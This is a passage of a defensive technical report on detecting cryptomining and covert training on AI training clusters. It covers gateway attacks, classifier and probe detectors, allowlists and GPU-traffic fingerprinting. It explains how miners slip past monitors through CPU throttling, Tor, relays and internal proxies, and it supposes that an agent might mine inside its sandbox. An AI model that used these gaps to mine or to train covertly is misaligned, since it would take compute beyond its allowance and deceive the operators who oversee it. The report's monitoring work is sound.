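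SANSAR can also send a stream of TCP connection requests to an address the attacker chooses, and it has a separate backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to regain access. This traffic would look different from mining traffic, so a detector trained to recognize Stratum would probably miss it. Removing only the miner after an alert would leave these other parts of the toolkit in place.

### ShadowRay 2.0 and attacks on AI gateways

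SANSAR used an entry point that miners had already exploited on a large scale. In 2025, the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign turned Ray clusters with Nvidia GPUs into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under common control. The botnet mined cryptocurrency and spread itself to more clusters. De Yeager's *ShadowRay 2.0* credits the security company Oligo with the discovery and dates an earlier wave to between September 2023 and March 2024. Both waves were possible because Ray's job service doesn't check who is submitting a job. This flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 but remained unpatched because Ray's developers had left out authentication by design.

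OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* reports that more than 230,500 Ray servers are exposed to the internet and that the campaign began in September 2024 or earlier. The server count includes exposed servers, not just infected ones, but it suggests that SANSAR's attacker didn't need an unusual target.

ShadowRay's miners hid less thoroughly than SANSAR's. They posed as ordinary system processes and limited their CPU use, and OffSeq advises operators to look for usage of around 60%. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* recommends alerts for usage approaching 100%, which would miss a miner that stays at 60%. An attacker who knows or guesses any fixed threshold can keep usage below it.

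Limiting the CPU does much less to hide the traffic. At the same difficulty, a miner running at 60% of full speed submits shares 60% as often, but its messages keep the same sizes and order. This might slightly affect a classifier that relies on the total volume of data, but it should hardly affect one that uses the sequence of packets.

Hive Pro also describes competing miners on the same systems. Unrelated attackers' miners may therefore connect an exposed server to several pools. An operator who confirms one pool may not have found all the mining on that machine.

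In 2026, miners also attacked AI gateways, which are servers that forward an organization's language model requests to the right provider, often with the organization's credentials. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), written for Microsoft, describes attacks on exposed AI systems, including gateways running LiteLLM. The attackers collected credentials, secured lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. A month earlier, *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described mining through gateways linked to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted AI models.

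PoeLLM is the largest of these gateway campaigns with a published count of infected servers. According to *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026), most of its victims were AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama, which runs language models locally. The malware finds its control servers by reading a poem on GitHub. One of SANSAR's components uses a program stored on the Ethereum ledger in a similar way. In both cases the attacker can move the control server without updating the infected machines, so a blocklist of control servers soon goes out of date. PoeLLM's first request to GitHub is also hard to spot on an AI system, where such requests are routine.

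Even gateways without GPUs matter to a cluster operator, because they may share the cluster's outbound connection. Their harmless traffic consists of encrypted exchanges with outside AI services. An operator who tunes a detector only on traffic from the compute nodes wouldn't know how many false alarms the gateways would add.

### Whether SANSAR's miners used Tor

SANSAR receives its commands through Tor, a network that sends traffic through a chain of relays to hide each end's address from the other. The Hacker News reports that the control program uses Tor to start and stop the miners, change their settings and collect their status. This doesn't establish how the miners reached their pool. They could connect to it directly even though the control program uses Tor, and the second backdoor in the same toolkit connects directly to its own control server.

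The earlier Linux malware Perfctl hid its mining traffic in Tor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Security experts claim new 'Perfctl' malware could pose a risk*. Tor adds delay, and a miner wastes some computation when it learns of a new block late. Because Monero's ledger gains a block only about every two minutes, a one-second delay would waste less than 1% of the computation, which an attacker who pays for neither the electricity nor the hardware can easily accept.

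The two routes would look very different to a classifier. Tor packs data into cells of equal size, and each message in the earlier Monero example would fit into a single cell, so the size differences that MineShark and CryptoCatch rely on would largely disappear. Tor can also carry several connections over one link to the first relay, so the mining messages might mix with SANSAR's control traffic. SANSAR's installation also included a program that makes Tor connections harder to recognize.

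Some of the traffic pattern would remain. The connection would still stay open for a long time and carry little data, and new mining jobs would still arrive at the rate the ledger adds blocks. MineHunter, which ignores packet sizes and looks for traffic that follows new blocks, might work better than a classifier that depends on sizes. No published test has tried either approach on SANSAR's traffic, so this is a prediction based on the detectors' designs.

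### Why a probe fails behind a tunnel or relay

A probe can contact only the address that the sensor observes. If a miner connects through a relay, that address belongs to the relay, so the probe's request for a mining job never reaches the pool. The relay either does not respond or responds in its own protocol.

The outcome depends on the type of server in between:

| Server that the sensor sees | Likely reply to a mining probe |
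|---|---|
| Public pool | A job or a mining error |
| Mining proxy with default settings | A job or a mining error |
| Private pool that admits only known miners | A refusal or nothing |
| End of an SSH tunnel | An SSH greeting |
| Tor relay | Nothing about mining |
| VPN server or general proxy | Nothing about mining |

Mining proxies are the exception. They send jobs to their miners over Stratum, so they can respond to a probe much as a pool would. CryptoCatch's good results with proxies came from these servers and don't apply to Tor, SSH or VPN connections.

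The effect on the detector follows from *s* and *q*, the shares of correct and false alarms that the probe confirms. After a negative reply,

new odds of mining = old odds × (1 − s) / (1 − q).

In CryptoCatch's test of known mining services, 147 of 149 addresses responded, so 1 − *s* was about 0.013. With *q* near zero, a negative reply would cut the odds of mining by a factor of about 75, which would justify dropping the alarm. Behind a relay that never gives a mining reply, *s* and *q* are both zero, so a negative reply does not change the odds.

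An operator usually doesn't know which of these situations applies. Suppose half of the 132 mining flows that CryptoCatch flagged on the campus network had gone through relays, and the classifier had still flagged them all. The probe would then have confirmed 66 flows and rejected 1,141, including 66 that were mining. Nearly 6% of the rejected flows would have been mining, compared with 0.5% of all encrypted traffic. The confirmed alarms would still have had a precision of 100%, so the operator couldn't have told from its statistics that the probe had missed 66 mining flows.

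The Brno detector can make the damage worse because it saves and reuses negative verdicts as well as positive ones. If twenty infected nodes mined through one relay, a single negative reply would clear all twenty. Repeating the probe daily, as the DNS over HTTPS detector does, wouldn't help because the relay would give the same reply each time.

MineShark copes better when a server doesn't answer a probe, because it keeps unconfirmed addresses under observation and ranks them by other evidence. A relay with long connections, high classifier scores and only one or two visitors could still rank near the top. However, MineShark's most successful follow-up to a failed probe was to search for other servers under the same domain. That search would probably fail for a relay, which normally shares no domain with the pool behind it.

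The relay may also belong to another victim. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes attacks on servers that run ComfyUI, a program for generating images with AI. The attackers used the hijacked machines to mine and to relay traffic for others. If the outside address in an alert belongs to such a machine, its owner may not know about the mining, and blocking the address could also cut off a legitimate service. If the hijacked machine is inside the cluster, some of its outbound traffic may come from strangers rather than from any local job.

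An operator can still learn something from the type of server that responds. SSH connections are common on research clusters for logging in and copying files, so an SSH greeting alone is weak evidence of mining. Tor has far fewer legitimate uses on a compute node. If the cluster's rules restrict outbound connections, an unapproved relay is already a violation, and the operator can investigate the node without proving that the relay leads to a mining pool. If the rules are looser, the operator should keep the alarm open until they can explain the connection using the scheduler's log and measurements from outside the node.

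## Running a mining detector on a training cluster's outbound traffic

None of the published false positive rates comes from a training cluster, so this section uses a hypothetical cluster as an example. It has 128 nodes with eight GPUs each, and thirty research groups share it through a scheduler. Some groups train language models for weeks, others adapt small models in a few hours, and one trains agents by reinforcement learning. All nodes reach the internet through one gateway. The sensor is on the internal side of the gateway, before address translation, so it records which node opened each connection.

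### What training jobs send to the outside

Most jobs report to an experiment tracker, a service that collects a job's metrics and charts them while the job runs. Weights & Biases records GPU, processor, memory, disk and network use every 15 seconds (Weights & Biases, *System metrics*). MLflow takes readings every 10 seconds and logs each one immediately (MLflow, *System metrics*). Users can change both intervals.

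The job also logs its own results, such as the loss, which measures the model's error. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, tells its users to log accuracy and loss at every training step, but this can exceed a tracker's rate limit. According to *Limits and performance*, Comet limits each access key to 15,000 submissions an hour and suggests that users who reach the limit report once per epoch (a full pass through the training data) instead of once per step. If a group runs 50 jobs under one key, each job can submit about once every 12 seconds.

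These uploads have no fixed size. Weights & Biases' *filestream* documents a 2024 version of the uploading code, in which one upload can combine training metrics, system readings, console output and a summary of the run. As a rough estimate, six readings for each of eight GPUs, at 40 bytes per reading, come to 1,920 bytes before compression, which is more than one full packet. A single-GPU job would need only 240 bytes. The same job could also send larger messages after a software update, since Weights & Biases (2026) began collecting extra readings from Nvidia's H100 and newer GPUs in April 2026.

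Other small, regular messages come from several sources:

- *Heartbeats* signal that a process is still running. Weights & Biases' *Why is my run showing as crashed* explains that the tracker marks a run as crashed when its heartbeats stop, so they have to continue for the whole job. NVIDIA FLARE, software for training one model across several sites without pooling their data, has a default interval of five seconds for one type of heartbeat. These messages cross the gateway only if the other end is outside the cluster.
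- *Metrics agents* monitor the machine rather than the model. The one in AWS's *Configure settings for basic profiling of system resource utilization* takes readings every half second by default and saves them to Amazon's S3 storage. Users can choose intervals from a tenth of a second to a minute. An agent may collect several readings before it uploads them, so the upload interval can be longer.
- *Console streams* copy a program's text output to a web address. The logger in Ultralytics, a library for training vision models, sends each line immediately by default and also clears its buffer every five seconds.
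- *License checks* are usually short exchanges when a commercial program starts, though some programs repeat them. Their size and timing depend on the vendor.

Dataset streaming and checkpoint uploads transfer much more data than mining. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, it takes up 14 gigabytes, or more than nine million full packets. A day of the Monero messages described earlier came to about 2.5 megabytes.

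Agents in training add traffic that is harder to predict. They may search the web, download software packages or run code on a remote machine. The destinations change with the task, so an operator would have to measure this traffic on its own cluster.

### Which features still separate mining from training

The table compares mining with trackers and heartbeats, the training traffic that most resembles it. The packet rate for trackers is an estimate.

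| Feature | Mining | Trackers and heartbeats | Still useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Hours to days | As long as the job | Hardly |
| Packets per minute | 13–60 for most currencies | About 16–48 | No |
| Packet sizes | A few recurring sizes, all small | Vary with what the job logs | Yes, except for heartbeats |
| Order | Pool sends jobs unprompted | Job reports and server replies | Yes, for most trackers |
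| Timing | Irregular gaps between submissions | Often follows a timer | Possibly |
| Destination | Pool or relay | Known service or a group's own server | Yes, with exceptions |

The packet rates of trackers and miners overlap almost completely. A small upload takes about four packets: the upload, the reply and an acknowledgment of each. One upload every 15 seconds makes about 16 packets a minute, one every 10 seconds makes 24, and one every five seconds makes 48. In the captures that *CryptoCatch* used for training, Ravencoin averaged 13 packets a minute, Ethereum Classic 17, Monero 41 and Conflux 60. Only Bitcoin was much higher, at 974. An operator could use packet rate to rule out bulk transfers, but not trackers.

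Packet sizes are more promising. Mining traffic repeats a few small sizes. An experiment tracker's uploads vary in size as console lines and metrics accumulate, and on an eight-GPU node an upload may fill a packet or more. Heartbeats are harder to tell from mining because they are also small and nearly constant in size. But a simple heartbeat has only one kind of message and one kind of reply, whereas mining has jobs, submissions and confirmations.

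The order of messages also helps, because a pool sends new jobs without being asked, while an ordinary web service waits for a request. A detector could look for inbound messages that don't follow an outbound one. This would avoid false alarms from most trackers, but not from every legitimate service. In federated training, for example, the order of messages is close to that of a mining session. A central server sends out a model, the sites do the computation and return their results, and the server combines them.

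Message size usually distinguishes federated training from mining. NVIDIA FLARE's listed default for streaming data is 4 megabytes between acknowledgments, which is more than the Monero miner exchanged with its pool in a day. A queue of short text tasks for agents would be harder to distinguish from mining, because the server sends a worker a task of a few hundred bytes and the worker computes for a while before returning a short answer.

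Timing could help in a slightly counterintuitive way, since mining is less regular than many legitimate connections. One measure of irregularity is

variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap.

A detector could use the timing of outbound messages to distinguish a miner from an experiment tracker. A miner submits results at random times, so the gaps between submissions have a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of about 1. For a tracker that uploads every 15 seconds, give or take 0.2 seconds, the figure is about 0.01. Twenty gaps would be enough to tell the two apart, which would take just over three minutes for a miner that submits every ten seconds on average. However, the detector would first have to pick out the submissions by size, and console output can be as irregular as mining. The method would need testing on real cluster traffic.

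Trackers also send different traffic when uploads fail. The Weights & Biases code waits between 2 and 60 seconds before it retries a failed upload, and can keep trying for seven days. A job that can't deliver its metrics may therefore send nearly identical messages at long intervals throughout that time. A classifier's training data won't include this pattern if it was recorded only while the tracker worked normally.

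The destination address is the simplest feature and probably the best. The operator can recognize the few addresses that belong to large experiment trackers without machine learning, but not those of small private servers. Weights & Biases users can choose the server that receives their data (*Class wandb.Settings*), and MLflow users can run their own. If a researcher rents a virtual machine to collect metrics from one job, the operator sees a long, sparse connection to an unknown address that no other job contacts, which looks much like a connection to a private mining pool.

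### MineShark's ranking on the invented cluster

MineShark first discards servers that only occasionally resemble a mining pool, then ranks the rest by connection length, model score and number of visitors. These steps suit a campus, where most harmless connections are short. On a training cluster, jobs that last for days cause problems, starting with the first step.

A tracker that uploads every 15 seconds sends about two packets each time, or 11,520 a day, which fills 230 of MineShark's 50-packet windows. In offline tests, MineShark's false positive rate was roughly one in a thousand harmless windows. At that rate, if windows are independent, 21% of such connections would trigger the model at least once in a day, and 50% within three days.

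MineShark would clear the tracker only if more than 90% of the suspicious connections to it had a single positive window. Among three-day tracker connections with any positive window, only 69% would have exactly one. For one-day connections the share would be 89%, still just under the limit. A tracker could therefore remain under suspicion solely because its connections are long. Windows from the same connection aren't independent, but that could lower these shares further, since a tracker whose messages resemble mining would trigger the model repeatedly.

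The interval between messages also affects whether the detector keeps a flow in memory. Xi and colleagues' detector drops an ordinary flow after 60 seconds without a packet, and a suspicious flow after 120 seconds. The flow from a tracker that sends a message every 15 seconds stays in memory for the whole job. The flow from an agent that uploads once a minute might be dropped repeatedly and never fill a window.

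Servers that remain after the first step are ranked. The example below uses invented values and counts three signs of mining: a connection lasting more than a day, a total score above 10, and no more than two nodes within two hours.

| Server | Longest connection | Total score | Nodes in two hours | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tracker | 10 days | −180 | 90 | 1 |
| One group's own tracker | 10 days | 20 | 1 | 3 |
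| Pool with one mining node | 2 hours | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Pool with 60 mining nodes | 3 days | 828 | 60 | 2 |
| Pool contacted from an agent's sandbox | 5 minutes | none | 1 | 1 |

The group's own tracker ranks first, above all three pools. Its score is positive only because of a classifier error, but one such error is enough to rank a server this high when the other two signs are common among harmless servers.

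Duration is the weakest of the three signs on this cluster. Mining connections averaging 1.9 hours stood out at Zhejiang, but that is short on a cluster where jobs run for days.

MineShark scores a server by adding up the scores of all risky connections to it, so many low-scoring connections can produce a high total. If 90 nodes connect to a public tracker with an average score of 0.5 per connection, the tracker's total is 45, about three times the average score of one mining connection. Averaging the scores instead would avoid this.

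The number of nodes that contact a server doesn't reliably distinguish a mining pool from an experiment tracker. Trackers normally have many visitors, and Weights & Biases advises users to stagger the start of their experiments so that simultaneous requests don't exceed its limits. But an intruder who infects 60 nodes gives the pool as many visitors as a tracker. The intruder could also run a mining proxy on one node and connect the other 59 to it over the internal network. Traffic at the gateway would then show only one node contacting the pool, even though many were mining. *CryptoCatch* assumes that every pool or proxy is outside the network, so its detector wouldn't find the internal connections either.

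The finding that at most two machines mine at the same pool may not be reliable even on a campus. Xi and colleagues saw only the public addresses that the gateway assigned after network address translation. Several machines can share one public address, so the true number could have been higher.

The scheduler's log would correct much of the ranking. A tracker's connection should start and end with its job, so a connection on a node with no job, or one that continues after the job ends, is worth checking however long it lasts. The operator could also count the accounts that contact a server instead of the nodes. Twenty groups might use the same tracker, but 60 nodes from a single account contacting the same pool would stand out. These checks wouldn't help much if the intruder infected nodes across many accounts, or if an agent mined within its own job.

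Retraining would help correct the classifier's mistakes. At each update, Xi and colleagues expand the training data with harmless connections that last longer and score higher than the average mining connection. On a training cluster, many of these would be tracker and heartbeat connections, which the classifier needs as examples of harmless traffic.

### Ten thousand long flows a day

A rough calculation shows how much work a two-stage detector would create. It counts only flows that last at least five minutes. The two traffic volumes are assumptions, and the detector's recall and its lower false positive rate come from the campus test in *CryptoCatch*:

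| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Long flows a day | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Mining flows among them | 5 | Assumed |
| Recall of the classifier | 88% | Campus test |
| False positive rate, lower case | 3.85% | Campus test |
| False positive rate, higher case | 30% | Assumed |
| Longest wait for one probe | 255 ms | CryptoCatch's measurements |

The higher rate allows for trackers and heartbeats that the classifier has never seen, but it may still be too low. If 40% of the long flows went to one tracker and the classifier always misclassified its traffic as pool traffic, the false positive rate would be at least 40%. On a cluster where many jobs use the same few services, a single service could largely determine the rate.

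The results, averaged over many days, are:

| | At 3.85% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Mining flows flagged | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Mining flows missed | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 385 | 2,999 |
| Precision before probing | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| Analyst time at five minutes per false alarm | 32 hours | 250 hours |
| Probing time, one attempt per alarm | Under 2 minutes | Under 13 minutes |
| Probing time, seven attempts per alarm | 12 minutes | 89 minutes |

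Without a probe, both false positive rates would be unmanageable, because the operator would need several full-time analysts at the lower rate and several dozen at the higher one. With a probe, checking the alarms takes less than an hour and a half of machine time a day, even at the higher rate. The actual time would be shorter because many alarms point to the same server. For example, if one tracker causes 2,000 false alarms, the operator can probe it once and use the saved result to dismiss the rest.

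This depends on the probe almost never mistaking a harmless server for a pool. CryptoCatch's campus test couldn't rule out an error rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the probe would wrongly confirm nine of the 2,999 false alarms each day, twice the number of real mining flows, and precision after probing would be only 33%. The errors would probably come from a few servers that respond unusually, so an analyst could find and exclude them. Still, a classifier that raises more false alarms needs a probe with a lower error rate.

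The probe only tests flows that the classifier has flagged, so it can't detect the mining flows that the classifier misses. In a 30-day month, the cluster has 150 mining flows, of which the classifier flags 132 and misses 18, or 0.6 a day.

The seriousness of these misses depends on how the mining flows are distributed across pools. If all five flows on a given day go to the same pool and each has an independent 12% chance of escaping, the classifier misses all five about once in 40,000 such days. A single correct alarm exposes the other flows through the list of known pools. If the five flows go to five different pools, the list doesn't help, and the operator misses at least one pool on nearly half of all days. The misses probably aren't independent, though, because a miner whose traffic differs from the classifier's training data may escape every day.

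### Probing without waiting for the classifier

At this scale, the operator could more simply probe the server behind every long flow. With one attempt each, 10,000 probes would take at most 43 minutes. With seven attempts each, they would take just under five hours, or far less if the operator probed each server only once a day. For miners that connect directly to pools as responsive as those in CryptoCatch's test, recall might rise from 88% to nearly 99%.

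The hypothetical cluster may not need the classifier as a filter. Filtering made sense at Zhejiang, where millions of flows were open at once, but on the cluster it saves a few hours of machine time and misses 12% of the mining flows. It would be better to use the classifier to rank the servers that don't respond to the probe, since the operator has no other evidence about them from the traffic. That ranking would include long tunnels and relays.

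One drawback of probing everything is that it contacts more servers unrelated to mining, and each one is another chance for a false confirmation. *CryptoCatch* also warns that pools can limit the number of connections from one address, so an operator who sends thousands of probes from a single address may reach those limits. It would be wise to probe from an address the cluster doesn't use, so that a service that blocks the prober doesn't also block the training jobs.

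An agent that mines in a short-lived sandbox might never produce a flow that reaches the five-minute limit, and probing every shorter flow would mean contacting every website an agent visits. On nodes that train agents, the operator could still run the classifier on short flows or compare their destinations with a list of known mining pools.

### Allowing only approved destinations

A stronger objection is that the cluster shouldn't need a detector. If the firewall allows outbound connections only to approved addresses, a miner can't reach a public pool. The firewall also records each failed attempt, so a miner that tries one pool after another would be easy to spot in the logs without a model of packet sizes.

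A cluster can block outbound connections and still use experiment trackers. Weights & Biases' *Why is my wandb run slow to initialize or upload* names firewall rules and proxy settings on clusters as a common cause of failed connections, so some clusters evidently restrict outbound traffic already. It also describes an offline mode, in which the job saves its metrics to disk and the user uploads them later. Comet has a similar mode. With offline logging, local copies of datasets and an internal store of software packages, many training jobs could run without any outbound connection. For a company that trains a few large models, blocking these connections is probably the best defence against mining.

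A list of approved destinations is harder to maintain on a research cluster, where thirty groups might need different datasets, software repositories and storage providers. The list has to be updated whenever those change. On 30 September 2026, for example, Weights & Biases moved its sign-in page to a domain of its parent company, CoreWeave. The old domain redirects to the new one, and programs that upload data should keep working, but a firewall that approved only the old domain would stop users from signing in until somebody updated the list.

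Large files can leave a less obvious gap because trackers may send them to a separate storage service through presigned links, which temporarily authorize a transfer. Weights & Biases (2026) mentions such links for uploads and downloads in its release notes, along with an option to store files with CoreWeave. Approving only the tracker's own address would block these transfers, but approving the whole storage service may also allow traffic to storage that belongs to strangers. At some cloud providers, the approved address range may also include rented virtual machines, where anyone could run a mining proxy.

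Agent training is the hardest case because an agent that learns to use the web needs a wider range of sites than a short list of allowed sites can provide. The operator could replace the live web with saved copies, but the agent would then learn from a narrower and older set of pages. If the training requires open access, the firewall can't block every mining pool in advance.

Even a strict system can miss traffic sent through an approved relay. For example, a group may be allowed to connect over SSH to a server at its own university, and that server can forward traffic anywhere. Many clusters also send all web traffic through a central proxy, which Weights & Biases has settings to support. A sensor beyond the proxy would record the proxy's address instead of the node's, so the operator needs a sensor between the nodes and the proxy, or the proxy's own logs, to identify the node.

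The list is still useful despite these gaps because it can leave so few servers to check that the operator no longer needs a classifier for them. If the firewall allows 300 servers, the operator can probe each one seven times in about nine minutes a day. The agent nodes can have looser rules and closer monitoring than the rest of the cluster. A classifier is most useful for approved servers that don't answer the probe, especially relays.

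### What a validation study would need to collect

A study of one real cluster could replace the assumptions in the calculations above with measurements. The main recording would contain the addresses, ports, packet sizes and packet times of all outbound traffic, without payloads. It should run for at least three months, because a shorter recording might miss changes from software updates. For example, Weights & Biases (2026) released four regular updates in versions 0.25 and 0.26 between February and April 2026.

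The researchers would also need the scheduler's log and the gateway's translation table to match each flow to a job. They should label every harmless flow by type (tracker, heartbeat, dataset, checkpoint, license check or tool call) and by software version. The most useful information is which kinds of connection cause false alarms, and an overall false positive rate would not show that. The data should also include interrupted jobs and tracker outages, because that is when retries occur.

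Real mining may be too rare to measure recall, so the researchers would have to run authorized miners. The number of independent mining sessions needed is about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²,

where r is the expected recall and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. For a recall of 88% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 162. The study would need that many for each situation in which it wants a separate figure. The most important are direct connections to a pool, connections through a relay, mining on many nodes at once, and short sessions inside an agent's sandbox. Some of the miners should share a node with a real training job, since the job may slow the miner and change the rate of its submissions.

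The study should probe every server, whether or not the classifier flags it, to measure how many pools the classifier misses and how often the probe misidentifies a harmless server as a pool. To show with 95% confidence that the probe misidentifies fewer than one in a thousand harmless servers, it would have to correctly reject about 3,000 different ones without an error. A cluster that uses only a few hundred outside servers can't provide that many, so several clusters would have to combine their results.

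The researchers should split training and test data by job and by server so that the same tracker doesn't appear in both. They should report alarms per day and per server as well as per flow, because a single busy tracker can dominate the per-flow rate.

The data would be sensitive even without payloads. Destinations and timing can reveal which datasets a group uses and when it trains, so each group would have to agree to the recording. A public release could leave out the addresses and keep the packet sizes and times, but other researchers could not then repeat the probes.

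## Covert training on the internal network, where there is no server to probe

A covert training run may send little or nothing through the gateway, but if it spans several nodes, the operator can measure its traffic on the internal network.

### What GPUs send each other during training

A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of data. A backward pass then computes the gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter, and the GPUs update the parameters. Three common methods divide this work:

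- *Data parallelism* gives every GPU a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. The GPUs combine their gradients before each update so that the copies stay identical.
- *Pipeline parallelism* gives each GPU a few consecutive layers. Each GPU sends its activations, or intermediate results, to the GPU with the next layers, and receives gradients of the same size during the backward pass.
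- *Tensor parallelism* splits the calculations within each layer, so the GPUs have to combine partial results several times per layer.

Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, work out the traffic for a small language model with about 128 million parameters on eight GPUs:

| Method | Data in one exchange | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 256 MB of gradients | Once per update |
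| Pipeline parallelism | 50 MB in each direction between neighboring GPUs | Once per batch |
| Tensor parallelism | 50 MB of partial results | Four times per layer, every 1.5 to 3 milliseconds |

Tensor parallelism communicates so often that it usually stays within one node, where the GPUs share a very fast connection such as Nvidia's NVLink. Data and pipeline parallelism tolerate slower links and commonly run between nodes. Large training runs combine all three.

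GPUs often combine their gradients with a ring all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from all GPUs and gives each one the total. Take a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs, with 2 bytes per gradient, so that each GPU holds 14 GB of gradients:

1. Each GPU divides its gradients into eight chunks of 1.75 GB.
2. In each of seven rounds, every GPU sends one chunk to the next GPU in the ring, which adds it to its own. After the seventh round, each GPU has the finished total for one chunk.
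3. In seven more rounds, the GPUs pass the finished chunks around the ring until each has all eight.

Each GPU therefore sends 14 chunks, or 24.5 GB, per step. With N GPUs and gradients of size M,

data sent per GPU = 2(N − 1)/N × M.

The amount each GPU sends approaches 2M as N grows, so adding GPUs barely changes it. If every GPU sent all its gradients to each of the other seven, it would send 98 GB.

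### Mining is nearly silent on this network

The main Monero capture in *CryptoCatch* averaged about 0.7 packets a second. A GPU in the example sends 24.5 GB in a single training step, which is about 16 million packets at 1,500 bytes each. The miner would need around nine months to exchange that many. Mining can resemble a training job's progress reports at the gateway, but on the internal network it is easy to tell apart from multi-node training.

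Mining packets may not reach the network that connects the GPUs. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster with 800 GPUs. Each node has eight network ports for GPU traffic, two for storage and a slower one for management. A miner's connection to the internet would not normally need the GPU ports.

An operator can look for training jobs whose nodes exchange too little traffic. If the scheduler lists a 16-node training job whose GPUs are busy, but the nodes exchange almost nothing for an hour, the job is probably doing something other than ordinary distributed training, and mining is one possibility. This check fails if the miner runs alongside a real training job, because the real job produces the traffic the operator expects to see.

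### Traffic measured in large training runs

Training traffic comes in short, repeated bursts. Meta's engineers, cited by Avesani and colleagues, describe few connections and bursts that last milliseconds, separated by periods of computation. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) measured traffic from training ResNet-50, an image model, and found peaks of more than 60 times the average rate over intervals as long as 5 milliseconds.

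Most of the data travels in a few very large flows, though the exact number depends partly on software settings. According to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), Meta's software opened 16 flows between each communicating pair of GPUs when it trained Llama 3 405B, to spread the load over several network paths. A detector that counted flows would therefore need to group them by GPU pair first.

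The traffic also repeats in detail. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analyzed a trace of an 18-billion-parameter model training on 256 GPUs and found 65,870 instances of flows competing for the same links, but only 1,488 distinct patterns. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) contrasts this repetition with ordinary cloud traffic, which is predictable in aggregate but random at small scales.

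On the SAKURAONE cluster, a 64-node job peaked at about 22.6 GB per second on each of a node's eight GPU ports, counting both directions, or roughly 180 GB per second for the node. These figures are averages over about a minute, which Konishi and colleagues warn can hide shorter bursts. If a training step takes three seconds, a one-minute average covers twenty steps, so it would show that the job communicates heavily but not the repeating pattern of the steps.

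### Flow records when traffic bypasses the operating system

Training clusters usually connect their nodes with RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets a network card copy data directly into another machine's memory. The operating system doesn't handle each packet, so ordinary packet-capture software on the node misses the traffic. The switches still forward every packet and can measure the traffic.

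The traffic records available depend on the type of network. RoCEv2, a version of RDMA for Ethernet, uses ordinary IP addresses and UDP, so a switch can produce a standard flow record. All RoCEv2 traffic uses destination port 4791, which identifies it as RDMA but doesn't identify the program that sent it. InfiniBand, the main alternative, has its own addressing scheme, and standard NetFlow or IPFIX exporters don't cover it, but its switches still count the bytes that pass through each physical port.

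Byte counters alone may not identify a job. On SAKURAONE, the switch counters summed all traffic in one section of the cluster, so a six-node job inflated the readings taken during a larger job. Counters on each node's network cards avoid this problem unless two jobs share a node.

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, obtained more detailed records from the switches of a commercial training platform. The switches copy the relevant parts of packets to a separate server, which records the addresses, start time, duration and size of each transfer. One long connection therefore produces many records. The system needs neither payloads nor software on the customers' machines, and it reconstructs jobs as follows:

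1. It groups all GPUs that exchange data, directly or through other GPUs.
2. It merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines, because the switches can't observe the tensor-parallel traffic that connects GPUs inside a machine.
3. It looks for longer pauses between transfers, which mark the boundaries between training steps.
4. It classifies each pair of GPUs. Transfers of constant size within a step indicate pipeline parallelism, and varying sizes indicate data parallelism.

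LLMPrism found 19 training jobs in one minute of records from 2,880 GPUs, and the team confirmed them with the users. It correctly identified the type of parallelism for every pair in five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each. In another test, it reconstructed the timing of a 1,024-GPU job with less than 0.3% error.

These results are strong, but Jiang and colleagues built LLMPrism to find the causes of slow training and didn't test it on hidden jobs. Its merging step could hide a covert job. If a permitted job used four GPUs on each of 16 nodes and a covert job used the other four, LLMPrism would combine them into a single job because they occupy the same machines. The test platform was also dedicated to training, so the results don't show how often LLMPrism would mistake a multi-node simulation or a large inference service for training.

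### Identifying a computation from its communication

Supercomputer operators faced a similar problem before large language models existed. In *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, Peisert (2010) wanted to determine whether a job matched what the user normally ran, what the user had requested computing time for, or something the machine was not supposed to run. Because he considered it very difficult to monitor a supercomputer's network in real time without slowing it down, he used logs from MPI, a standard that scientific programs use to exchange messages. The logs listed the type, size and number of messages each processor sent.

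Peisert trained classifiers mostly on 64-processor runs and tested them on 256-processor runs. His first attempt treated each processor as a separate example and mostly failed. His second summarized each run as a whole, with extra detail about the first two processors, and the best methods identified eight of nine programs. He left out a tenth because the training data had no example of it. So few runs can show that the idea is plausible, but not how accurate it would be in practice.

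*Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (Whalen, Peisert and Bishop, 2012) expanded the data to 1,681 logs from 29 scientific programs. Its best classifiers had an average F1 score of about 88%. That score is for classifying individual log entries, so an operator who combined thousands of entries from one job might identify the job more reliably. But the researchers split the entries at random for cross-validation, so entries from the same run could appear in both the training and test data. This can inflate the score, as with CryptoCatch's ten-packet windows.

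Most errors were between programs that perform similar calculations. PARATEC, a materials science program, was the hardest to recognize, with a recall of 63%. About 11% of its missed entries were labeled as VASP, another materials science program. Two training runs of the same language model on different data would be much harder to tell apart than these two programs, because the runs would use the same software and perform the same operations.

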